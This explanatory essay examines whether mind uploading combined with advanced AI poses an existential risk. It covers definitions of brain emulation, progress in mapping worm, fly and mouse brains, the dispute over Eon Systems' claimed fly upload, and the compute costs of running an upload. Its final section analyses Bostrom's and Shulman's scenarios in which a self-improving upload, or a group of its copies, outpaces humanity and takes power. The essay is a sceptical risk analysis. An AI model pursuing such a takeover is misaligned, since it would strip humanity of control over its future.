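# Existential risk from mind uploading combined with advanced AI, and the timelines assumed

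## What uploading, strong AI and existential risk mean here

Mind uploading is the transfer or copying of a particular person's mind to a computer. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and neuroscientists do not yet have a faithful working copy of even a worm's nervous system. Writers on the future have long treated uploading as a possible way to outlive the body, and since about 2001 some have also treated it as a threat to humanity as a whole. They disagree about what would do the harm. Some fear that one uploaded person would increase their own intelligence until nobody could stop them. Others fear that the brain research needed for uploading would help AI developers build a dangerous machine sooner. Other worries are that copied workers would leave people with bodies unable to earn a living, or that all of humanity would upload itself and not survive the procedure.

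All of these arguments combine uploading with advanced AI, and they depend on a handful of terms that different writers use differently.

### Copying a brain

The usual proposal for uploading is whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail, then writing a software model so faithful to it that the model behaves in essentially the same way. The term "emulation" comes from computer science, where a program mimics a machine by reproducing its low-level functions. An emulation has to produce the right outward results by the same internal steps as the original, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to get the results right.

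They also define simulation and emulation formally. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a system at time *t*, and *I* its input. The system's state changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state, it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. It emulates the original only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, up to a relabelling of the states. This excludes systems that match the original's outputs only because *G* has been adjusted, while their internal workings are quite different.

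No model of a brain could meet the standard if it were applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start in very slightly different states will diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

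*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it isn't there.

Definitions of a "whole" emulation vary. Zanichelli and colleagues require the model to include at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses a behavioural test instead, on which the program has to behave "truly as a human" even over long periods. A model that cannot learn could pass the first test and fail the second. It could include every neuron and the full connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which) but lack the update rules,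 by which neurons and synapses change with experience. A 2026 post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, calls such a model a "frozen-weights approximation". It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory. Such a model could not carry out a plan over months or hold down a research job, so the arguments about existential risk have to be about emulations that pass the behavioural test.

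In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an individual one, which keeps most of the memories and skills of a particular brain. An upload is a running emulation of the individual kind. On Bostrom's earlier account, in *Existential Risks* (2002), a successful upload also preserves the original's values and consciousness. The roadmap treats these properties separately. For example, an uploaded accountant whose colleagues cannot tell her messages from those of the original meets its criterion for filling a social role. Whether she has any experiences and whether she is the same person who was scanned are two separate, further questions.

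Most of the arguments don't depend on the answers to those two questions, because an upload with no inner life could seize power just as well as one with a rich inner life. The answers matter a great deal if humanity uploads itself. In that case, much depends on whether functionalism is true, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of.

Partial brain emulation has a narrower and a looser meaning. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term for an emulation of a subsystem or a small volume of the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses it for anything that embodies some of what makes human brains powerful, along with the tools and knowledge needed to build it. One example is a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron, which would not speak or think but would capture something that intelligence relies on. An accurate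 model of the nerve cells that drive a lobster's stomach would fit the first meaning but not the second, because it reproduces part of a nervous system without bringing anyone closer to a thinking machine.

A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* objected to treating all of this research as one category and preferred to ask what each piece of it enables. He thinks a copy that merely stores what a brain already knows adds little, since language models already do that, but a model of how the brain works out something new could be very dangerous. His objection seems right as a warning about the term "partial emulation", which covers things with very different consequences. An argument that switches between them needs careful checking.

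### Two meanings of strong AI

The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. Many writers on the future of AI use the phrase for AI that can match a human across the usual range of mental work, also known as artificial general intelligence or AGI. A program that could run a company, argue cases in court and design drugs as well as people do now would be strong AI in this second sense. Searle could agree that the program had these abilities and still deny that it understood a word, because he held that following rules for symbols does not amount to understanding them. From here on, strong AI means human-level general ability or better, because a machine can be dangerous without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

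An upload of a capable person would also pass the ability test, because it would have human-level ability and run on a computer. De novo AI is AI that people design or train without copying a brain. A language model is de novo even though people wrote the text it trained on. People who ask whether uploads will come before strong AI mean strong AI that isn't itself an upload.

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. A machine that does physics like a competent physicist and law like a competent lawyer is strong AI. To be a superintelligence, it would have to far outperform the best physicists, the best lawyers, and the experts in nearly every other field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is neither, because it only plays chess.

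### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. A risk can threaten one person, a local group or all of humankind. It is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it annihilates or permanently cripples them. Existential risks are global in scope and terminal in intensity.

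Tyranny falls under the definition when it is permanent. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be extremely horrible, as Bostrom acknowledges, but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. If a world government had surveillance or mind-control technology good enough to defeat every revolt forever, billions of people might go on living under it, but whatever else they and their descendants could have done or become would be lost, just as if they had died. The second half of the definition would therefore apply even though humanity had not gone extinct.

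Bostrom divided the possible disasters into four kinds. A "bang" is a fairly sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into what he called posthumanity, a society whose people have far greater abilities and much longer lives. A "shriek" does produce posthumans, but only in a narrow and mostly undesirable form. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything that people value. He classed a takeover by a self-improving upload as a shriek because the resulting world might be technically impressive and still reflect the wishes of one selfish person.

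The definition of existential risk covers "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens*. If everyone uploaded, and the uploads were conscious and flourished, the biological species could die out without an existential disaster. The same events would arguably be one of the worst disasters possible if the uploads felt nothing, and an outside observer might not be able to tell the difference.

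"Risk" here also depends on what people know at the time. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk at the time because nobody could yet rule it out. By this standard, uploading can pose an existential risk even if it later proves unworkable, and whether the probability is one in ten or one in a billion.

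### Four orders of arrival

Which disaster is in play depends heavily on what gets built first.

Uploads might come before strong AI, as Bostrom's takeover scenario supposes. The danger is that one upload, or a workforce of copies, takes power or livelihoods from everybody who still has a biological brain. Salamon argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, that emulation is not a stable stage because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. On that view, a world that gets uploads first still has to face de novo AI unless somebody stops the research.

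Developers might instead build strong AI from partial emulations, before anyone has a complete one. The danger is that they would get the brain's ability to think without the human values that normally come with it, and sooner than they otherwise would have. The underlying difficulty, as Salamon pointed out, is that the three inputs to emulation (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) also speed up brain-like AI. This case can be hard to tell apart from the one in which uploads come first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical emulation whose makers have filled the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. They might sincerely call it an upload, and it is just like a human for thirty seconds at a time, but it does not learn as a human does and becomes more and more alien over longer periods.

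Strong AI might also come first and then do the science that makes uploading possible. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expects this order and says that basically everyone who has thought about the matter does too, though this is one writer's impression, not a survey result. The AI might destroy or subjugate humanity before any uploads exist to help, or it might offer a form of uploading that large numbers of people accept and do not survive. Salamon raised a mixed case in which people use a limited, partly controlled AI to produce emulations, which then work on a more advanced AI.

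Finally, both uploading and strong AI may be a long way off. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an engineering essay, calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task", and strong AI could stall for other reasons. The danger is that humanity never gets past its present limits, or that an unrelated catastrophe strikes first. Bostrom listed "technological arrest" among his crunches, though he thought crunches much less probable than bangs. He also noted that if a good future has to include most of the people alive today, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then. He left open whether one should judge the future that way.

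### Three quantities called a timeline

"Timeline" can mean at least three things in this debate. The first is the arrival date, the year the first upload or the first strong AI runs. The second is the time between the two arrivals. The third is the length of the takeoff, the period between the first human-level machine mind and far more capable ones. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years to decades.

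A forecaster can be right about any of these and wrong about the rest. Sandberg's Monte Carlo model of brain emulation, which runs through many random combinations of assumptions, treats when emulation would emerge separately from how quickly it would go from a primitive to a mature state. Much of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concerns the gap between AGI and human emulation. The post estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would still take about six months at the very optimistic end and more realistically over a year, because scanning, chemistry and animal trials take time however capable the AI planning them is. A one-year gap is compatible with strong AI arriving in either 2028 or 2060.

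It is tempting to assume that a distant date at least means a gentle arrival. Two invented worlds show why it need not.

In the early world, the first upload runs in 2030. It needs 20,000 advanced chips to think at human speed, and there are 100 million such chips on Earth (both numbers are close to those that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses for 2027). Even if every other use of the chips stopped, they could run only 5,000 uploads. If this capacity doubles every two years, reaching 5 million uploads would take ten doublings, or twenty years, which gives governments time to pass laws and other people time to upload.

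In the late world, neuroscientists need another fifty years to work out the update rules, and chips keep improving in the meantime. The first upload runs in 2080. It needs one chip, and there are 5 billion of them. Making another upload now takes about as long as copying a file, so the population could go from one to billions within weeks. This leaves people almost no time to react, despite the fifty extra years of warning. Billions of copies of one person are a larger research workforce than any in history, though not a superintelligence, and they could start building one straight away.

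If uploading arrives late, spare computing power will already be in place when the last missing piece of a machine mind is found. This is called a hardware overhang, and Salamon gave it as one of the main reasons to expect sudden change from digital minds. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that, broadly speaking, it appears safer for brain emulation to happen sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. That reasoning assumes that computing power is not the last piece to arrive. If neuroscientists already have the scans and the update rules, and are only waiting for a big enough computer, the first upload will take up one of the largest computers on Earth whatever the year, leaving no idle capacity for a second upload.

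## How a brain would be copied, and how far the work has got

How a brain is copied determines whether computing power, scans or the update rules will be the last missing piece. In the usual plan, technicians preserve a brain, scan it, and trace every neuron and connection through the images. Modellers then work out how each neuron behaves and run the result on a computer, joined to a real or simulated body. Neuroscientists have tried each step on small animals, and they are much better at mapping a brain than at working out what its parts do.

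### Preserving, scanning and tracing

Neurons signal to each other at synapses, most of which are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. EEG and fMRI, the common ways to monitor a living human brain from outside, can't pick out single neurons, let alone synapses. Microscopes can, but light scatters in tissue, so in a living brain they only reach the shallow layers. Mapping the complete wiring of a large brain therefore requires taking it out of the skull. Technicians fix its structure with chemicals, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section. This destroys the brain, so a team gets only one attempt at each. If a molecule the team did not record later turns out to matter, nobody can measure it in that brain.

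Most existing wiring maps come from electron microscopy, which shows individual synapses clearly but reveals very little of the chemistry that partly determines what a synapse does, such as which receptors it has. The main alternative is expansion microscopy, in which technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells and enlarges it up to twenty times, making the synapses visible under an ordinary light microscope. Coloured labels attached to particular proteins survive the swelling, so the same scan can record some of the missing chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have used high expansion to trace every neuron in small pieces of mouse cortex and, separately, have imaged whole mouse brains quickly at lower resolution. Researchers have not yet done both at once.

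Software then follows each neuron from one image to the next. It sometimes joins two neurons or splits one in two, and people have to find and fix these mistakes. The largest human sample mapped in this much detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of a brain. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

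A whole human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Nobody has counted the synapses, but common estimates range from around 100 trillion to several hundred trillion. An image of one cubic millimetre of brain, divided into cubes 10 nanometres on a side, would contain 10¹⁵ cubes. At one byte per cube, that is a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. A mouse brain is somewhat under 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain a little over a million, so the images would take up about 500 petabytes for the mouse and over a million petabytes for the human. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives matching figures. An earlier version gave figures twice as high, which is consistent with storing two bytes per cube.

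### What a scan would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. According to Asimov Press, the imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Paying people to check the tracing would add $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. The total comes to roughly $100–300 per neuron.

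Max Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation project and wrote the Asimov Press essay, now sees a path to a full map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron. His first reason is expansion microscopy. The second is a set of protein "barcodes" from E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, which make each neuron light up in its own colour so that software can match broken fragments. The third is PATHFINDER, a Google tool that can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of traced tissue an hour. At that rate, a single stream would take around 750 years to check a mouse brain, so a five-year project would need about 150 streams in parallel.

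Past falls in cost give his estimate some support. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per checked neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But the mouse estimate requires a further seventyfold fall, and mouse neurons are large, with complicated branches that make checking harder. The estimate also assumes that promising methods that have worked separately will work together on a whole brain. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain for anything close to the projected $100 million.

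Even if Schons is right about the mouse, a human brain would cost about $120 billion at the same price per neuron and over $8 trillion at the zebrafish price.

### From a wiring diagram to a working model

A connectome gives the connections between neurons but not what a signal does when it arrives. A common simplified model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, shows how much is missing. It treats the neuron as a leaky container of electric charge:

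τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I(t)

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ its resting voltage, *I* the current arriving from other neurons and *R* the cell's electrical resistance. The constant τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. If *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Even this simple model requires values for τ, *R* and the threshold, as well as the strength of every incoming synapse and whether it excites or inhibits the neuron. An electron microscope image doesn't show any of these directly.

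Modellers get such numbers by recording from living neurons, which is much harder than imaging dead ones. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anybody had recorded over 90% of the neurons at once. Even a complete recording may not show which neurons drive which. If neurons B and C always fire just after neuron A, A may drive both, or A may drive B and B drive C. Researchers can find out by silencing B with optogenetics, which uses genetic modification to make chosen neurons respond to light, but they have done little of this at the scale an emulation needs.

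For these reasons Zanichelli and colleagues call current models "severely data-constrained". Simulating a large brain also strains computer memory and the links between chips, but a bigger computer would not supply the missing measurements. Zanichelli's group particularly values the exceptionally rare data that combine wiring and activity from the same animal.

The gap between mapping and recording may never close for large brains, because only a preserved brain can be kept under a microscope for years. To get around this, they propose measuring everything in small animals, learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, and then applying those predictions to scans of larger brains. The table, based on figures from them and Asimov Press, shows how uneven progress has been.

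| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | all, in several individuals | about half | basic models of all neurons; a detailed one of 136, with a body that crawls |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain scanned, checking under way | about 80% of the brain | basic models of all neurons; wiring-based ones of single circuits, such as eye control |
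| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain and nerve cord | tens of thousands | whole brain with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 0.2% | about 1 million | regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 0.00007% | tiny samples from patients | all neurons, with guessed wiring |

The human model in the last row shows that a simulation can match the human brain's neuron count without copying anyone's brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. Five minutes of brain time took ten hours to run, or 1/120th of normal speed. The researchers had estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show a single connection. The model also had only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain. The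 project is evidence about how large a simulation supercomputers can handle.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring

In 1986 John White and his colleagues published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, after fifteen years of tracing its neurons by hand on printed images. Other teams have since mapped about ten more worms. Nobody has yet built a very good digital emulation of the worm, which suggests that a connectome is not nearly enough to make one.

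A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues helps to explain why. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes over 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them.

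The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, began in 2011 and can show a worm-like body moving. In the version its developers describe, signals ran from the simulated neurons to the body but not back again. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added signals in the other direction, so its simulated worm senses its surroundings and moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. It models 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons. Its developers checked their single-neuron models against direct electrical recordings for five of these and filled in the rest by grouping similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity looked right. This is an advance on OpenWorm, but a network tuned to produce the right activity may do so through different mechanisms from those in a real worm.

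Another approach trains a neural network to predict the worm's brain activity from past recordings, without modelling the biology. Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 time steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. In the type of network that scaled best, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues use this result to estimate how much data it would take to predict 180 steps, or about two minutes. If predicting nine times further requires the error to fall ninefold, the data must double about 4.9 times (log 9 / log 1.57). That is around 30 times as much data, or over 8,000 worms. The result would be two minutes of prediction for an animal with 300 neurons, with no model of what the worm senses or does. A better method might need far less data, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how much work remains.

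### The fruit fly, the mouse and an "upload"

Wiring data has been most useful so far in the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a model made of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in a pattern that roughly matched recordings from real flies. Separately, Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's motion vision from its wiring, trained it on a visual task, and found that it predicted the activity of real neurons across dozens of experiments. Both results suggest that, for some circuits at least, wiring and very simplified neurons are enough to predict a surprising amount of neural activity.

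The largest comparable piece of mouse brain is the cubic millimetre of visual cortex that the MICrONS project published in 2025. It has about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses detected by software. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which would be only 2–3% of a mouse brain.

In March 2026 a San Francisco startup called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly beside an animation of its brain activity. The fly walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and millions of people saw the claim.

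Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was much more modest. It describes joining Shiu's brain model to an existing virtual body called NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model, and activity spreads through the connectome. The program then reads the activity of a few "descending" neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements use these instructions to move the body, and the cycle starts again. The team used only a few of the more than a thousand descending neurons in a real fly, and chose by hand how strongly they would affect the body. It also called the visual activity "decorative", because it hardly affected the fly's behaviour,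 and acknowledged that learning and changes in hunger or arousal were largely missing.

Critics focused on how much of the behaviour came from the simulated body. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon's model had none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the video would look much the same with a short script in place of the whole connectome: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly objects that a body with walking built in can turn a badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation research, wants tests that compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's.

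In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The experiment did not replicate Eon's, because Eon had chosen its links between brain and body by hand. One of the journal's reviewers noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, and another asked for a comparison with a randomly wired network. Even so, the experiment shows that a walking body is very weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. The result doesn't count against Shiu's original model, which he and his colleagues had tested against the activity of real neurons.

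Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was fair to say Eon's demonstration was "not a full blown copy of a fly". He also co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, whose web edition discloses that he holds shares in Eon. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, a private adviser to Eon, wrote that he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg has answered that uploading comes in levels. But if any model with real wiring counts as a partial upload, Shiu's 2024 model was already one, and Eon's demonstration added a body.

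In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported the release of a map of an adult male fly's brain and the previously missing nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons. Within days people had connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had been trained on a single song and could not play others.

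### The rules for learning

A real fly that gets an electric shock while smelling an odour will tend to avoid that odour afterwards. A model with fixed connections would approach the odour on the hundredth trial just as it did on the first. It might look convincing for the first few minutes, but it would fail the behavioural test that an upload has to pass in the arguments about existential risk.

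Brains change at several speeds. A synapse that has just been active may be stronger or weaker for the next second or so. Repeated activity can strengthen it for hours or longer, and over days and weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Modellers do have formulas for parts of this. One of the best known, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one. The change in strength is

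Δw = A · e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δ*t* is the delay between the two firings, *A* is the largest possible change and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the delay grows. If the order is reversed, the synapse weakens instead. Researchers developed such formulas largely from neurons that they stimulated in controlled patterns in the laboratory. Whether the same formulas would keep a whole brain stable and sensible through a year of ordinary life is unknown.

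The real rules for how synapses change are difficult to measure because the methods that show enough detail only work on dead tissue, which is also why scanning is destructive. Ideally, researchers would look at millions of identified synapses, let the animal live for a day, and look at them again, together with the molecules that changed them. Instead, they get one snapshot per brain. Methods that work on living animals can follow some synapses over time, but not every synapse in a brain and all its chemistry.

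An emulation with slightly wrong update rules could seem fluent at first but become increasingly unlike the original as its experiences accumulated. Similarly, some sedatives leave a person able to hold a conversation that they won't remember the next day.

Not every standard for emulation covers this problem. In the web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues require a "minimal brain emulation" to have nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring, varied cell types and realistic timing, but they don't list learning. Schons includes learning among his requirements for a viable emulation, and says that no existing model meets them all.

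Commenters on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disagreed about how exact the rules must be. One was optimistic, because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and brains evolved to work in noisier conditions. Another replied that rounding errors are mostly independent and tend to cancel out, while a missing signalling pathway would push the whole brain in the same direction, as a tiny dose of LSD does. The second commenter seems right that these are different kinds of error. The optimist answered that the second kind would show up in a small dish of neurons, so researchers could catch it cheaply. That may work for drug-like effects that appear within minutes, but it would help much less with errors that take months to appear.

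A third commenter asked whether an imperfect human upload would lose its abilities or its human values first. An upload that lost its abilities first would probably just be broken, but one that lost its values first could be a capable mind with aims that nobody chose, which would be much worse. No experiment on worms or flies has come close to answering this question.

### Which technical premises hold up

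There is good evidence that researchers can map the complete wiring of a small brain, that the cost per neuron has fallen steeply, and that a wiring map with simplified neurons can predict some of what real circuits do. Some arguments, such as that brain research will give AI developers useful ideas, depend only on these findings and don't require a complete emulation of any brain.

The prospect of mapping a mouse brain, and then a human one, is extrapolated from these results. The task looks like a problem of money, automation and time, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no physical barrier like the one that limits recording from living brains. The cheap mouse map would test whether the new methods work together on a whole mammalian brain.

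Uploading a particular person depends on untested premises. Nobody has shown that rules learned from flies and fish can predict from a scan how human neurons behave, or that any set of update rules will keep an emulated brain working normally for months. The models described here have not been tested for whether they keep an individual animal's memories. Researchers could test this by training a fly to avoid an odour, scanning its brain, and checking whether the model avoids the odour too. The scenarios in which uploads seize power or replace human workers assume that a person's upload would pass an equivalent test covering decades of memories and skills.

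## The argument that an early upload could take over

An upload that kept a person's memories, skills and judgement for years would at first be no more dangerous than the person was. Bostrom described how it could become far more dangerous in a scenario he called take-over by a "transcending upload". The upload, or whoever runs it, makes it more intelligent by running it faster, giving it more computing power or streamlining its design. The smarter upload then works out how to make itself smarter still, and the process repeats. If this happens suddenly, one upload could greatly exceed human intelligence while everyone else's intelligence stays roughly the same. It could invent new technologies before anyone else, and might be able to stop other people from uploading. If it were selfish, the result would be what Bostrom called a "shriek".

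Bostrom listed the disasters in each of his categories roughly in order of probability. He put this one first among the shrieks, ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. The argument has five premises:

1. Somebody makes a working upload before anybody builds strong AI.
2. It is much easier to speed up, copy and edit an upload than a living brain.
3. Each improvement helps the upload to find the next one, so improvement feeds on itself.
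4. One upload, or one group, gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it.
5. Its aims are bad, or become bad later.

Bostrom's version of the argument relies mainly on superhuman intelligence. He thought it extremely unlikely that robots of merely human ability would exterminate humanity in a conventional war. Carl Shulman later developed a version in which a group of loyal copies of one person takes over. This version requires a great many copies, but they don't need to improve themselves or be any smarter than the original person.

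The assumption that uploads come first looks doubtful. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away", and Asimov Press also expects it to take decades rather than years. If strong AI arrives sooner, machines will already be able to do most of what the first upload can do, probably for less money, and the upload will have no lead to exploit. The scenario therefore requires something to delay AI, such as a long technical stall or a ban that exempts uploads. Bostrom only asked readers to suppose that uploads come first, and the argument's other premises matter only if they do.

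### What it would take to run one upload

Copying an upload would cost more than copying a small program, which costs almost nothing, because each copy needs a computer to run on and a human brain would need a very large one.

Most of the work lies in the synapses. In the more realistic of two designs that Zanichelli and colleagues considered, the computer updates each of about 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, with roughly eight arithmetic operations per update:

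1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The H100, an Nvidia chip that forecasters often use as a unit of AI computing power, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of the required kind per second, so an upload would need around 200,000 H100s. However, most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all of those updates would be to synapses that had received no signal. If the program instead updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, a few thousand chips could do the arithmetic.

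Memory is then the harder problem. The computer has to store the state of every synapse, whether or not it is active, along with the extra variables that let it learn. This takes perhaps 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the upload still needs over 40,000 chips. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce the memory needed to about 2 petabytes and the number of chips to somewhere near 20,000, the figure in the invented early world above. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after such pruning.

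At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

The upload could not run much faster than a person either. The simulated neurons advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish one step before any of them can start the next. At five times human speed, each step must take 20 microseconds. Each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons and needs around 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves 9 for the synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times human speed, the whole step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, but updating the neurons alone takes longer than that. So an hour of the upload's thinking costs between $8,000, at five times human speed, and $40,000, at human speed, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

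The people who first argued about these scenarios had very different numbers in mind. In a debate under the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Shulman imagined uploads doing a hundred years of study in eight hours and then splitting into a million copies, each thinking a thousand times faster than a human. The studying alone requires about 110,000 times human speed. At five times human speed, it would take twenty years. A million copies would need 20 billion chips, while forecasts put the world's stock at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. All of those chips together could run 2,000 uploads. One per cent of the chips could run 20 uploads, which at five times human speed would do the thinking of 100 people for around $7 billion a year.

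Even these figures depend on software that nobody has written. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that in 2025, simulating a resting mouse cortex in detail required Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer.

### What cheaper models would change

Shiu's fly model produced useful results with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are far simpler than the ones assumed above. Using them in a human upload would barely reduce the number of chips, because most of the memory holds synapses. The upload would run faster, though, because updating the neurons takes up much of each step. Communication between chips would then limit the speed, since at a hundred times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to go from one chip to another and back. An upload with simple neurons might therefore reach tens of times human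 speed at the same hourly cost.

The cost falls a lot only if reproducing the important parts of what a brain does takes much less computing than faithfully copying its biology. Joseph Carlsmith studied the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. That would take 15 H100s, at a total of $30 an hour, and 1% of the chips in 2026 could run about 27,000 such minds.

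But his estimate is about doing tasks as well as a brain, which doesn't require reproducing a particular person. Fifteen chips hold 1.2 terabytes, so fitting an upload on them would mean compressing a person's 2 petabytes of synaptic data to less than a thousandth of its size without losing their memories or character. Distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, could plausibly capture how someone reacts over the next few seconds. To capture how they change over years, the trainers might first have to run the computationally demanding original for years.

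In a debate with Hanson, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an emulation several orders of magnitude cheaper without understanding the brain well enough to write a new AI from scratch. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably include a lot of unnecessary detail. Both seem right about different savings, because skipping idle synapses requires very little understanding of how people think but fitting a person onto 15 chips requires a great deal. Anyone with that much understanding can probably build strong AI directly, so the upload may have no head start.

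| Type of model | Chips per upload | Cost per hour | Top speed | Uploads on 1% of 2026 chips | What remains of the takeover argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed neurons | 20,000 | $40,000 | about 5 times human | 20 | Very little, unless a few costly minds can make themselves far smarter |
| Simple neurons | 20,000 | $40,000 | perhaps tens of times human | 20 | Bostrom's single fast mind is more plausible; Shulman's large group is not |
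| Compressed to 10¹⁵ operations per second | 15 | $30 | unknown | 27,000 | Both versions, if the result is still the same person and strong AI hasn't arrived |

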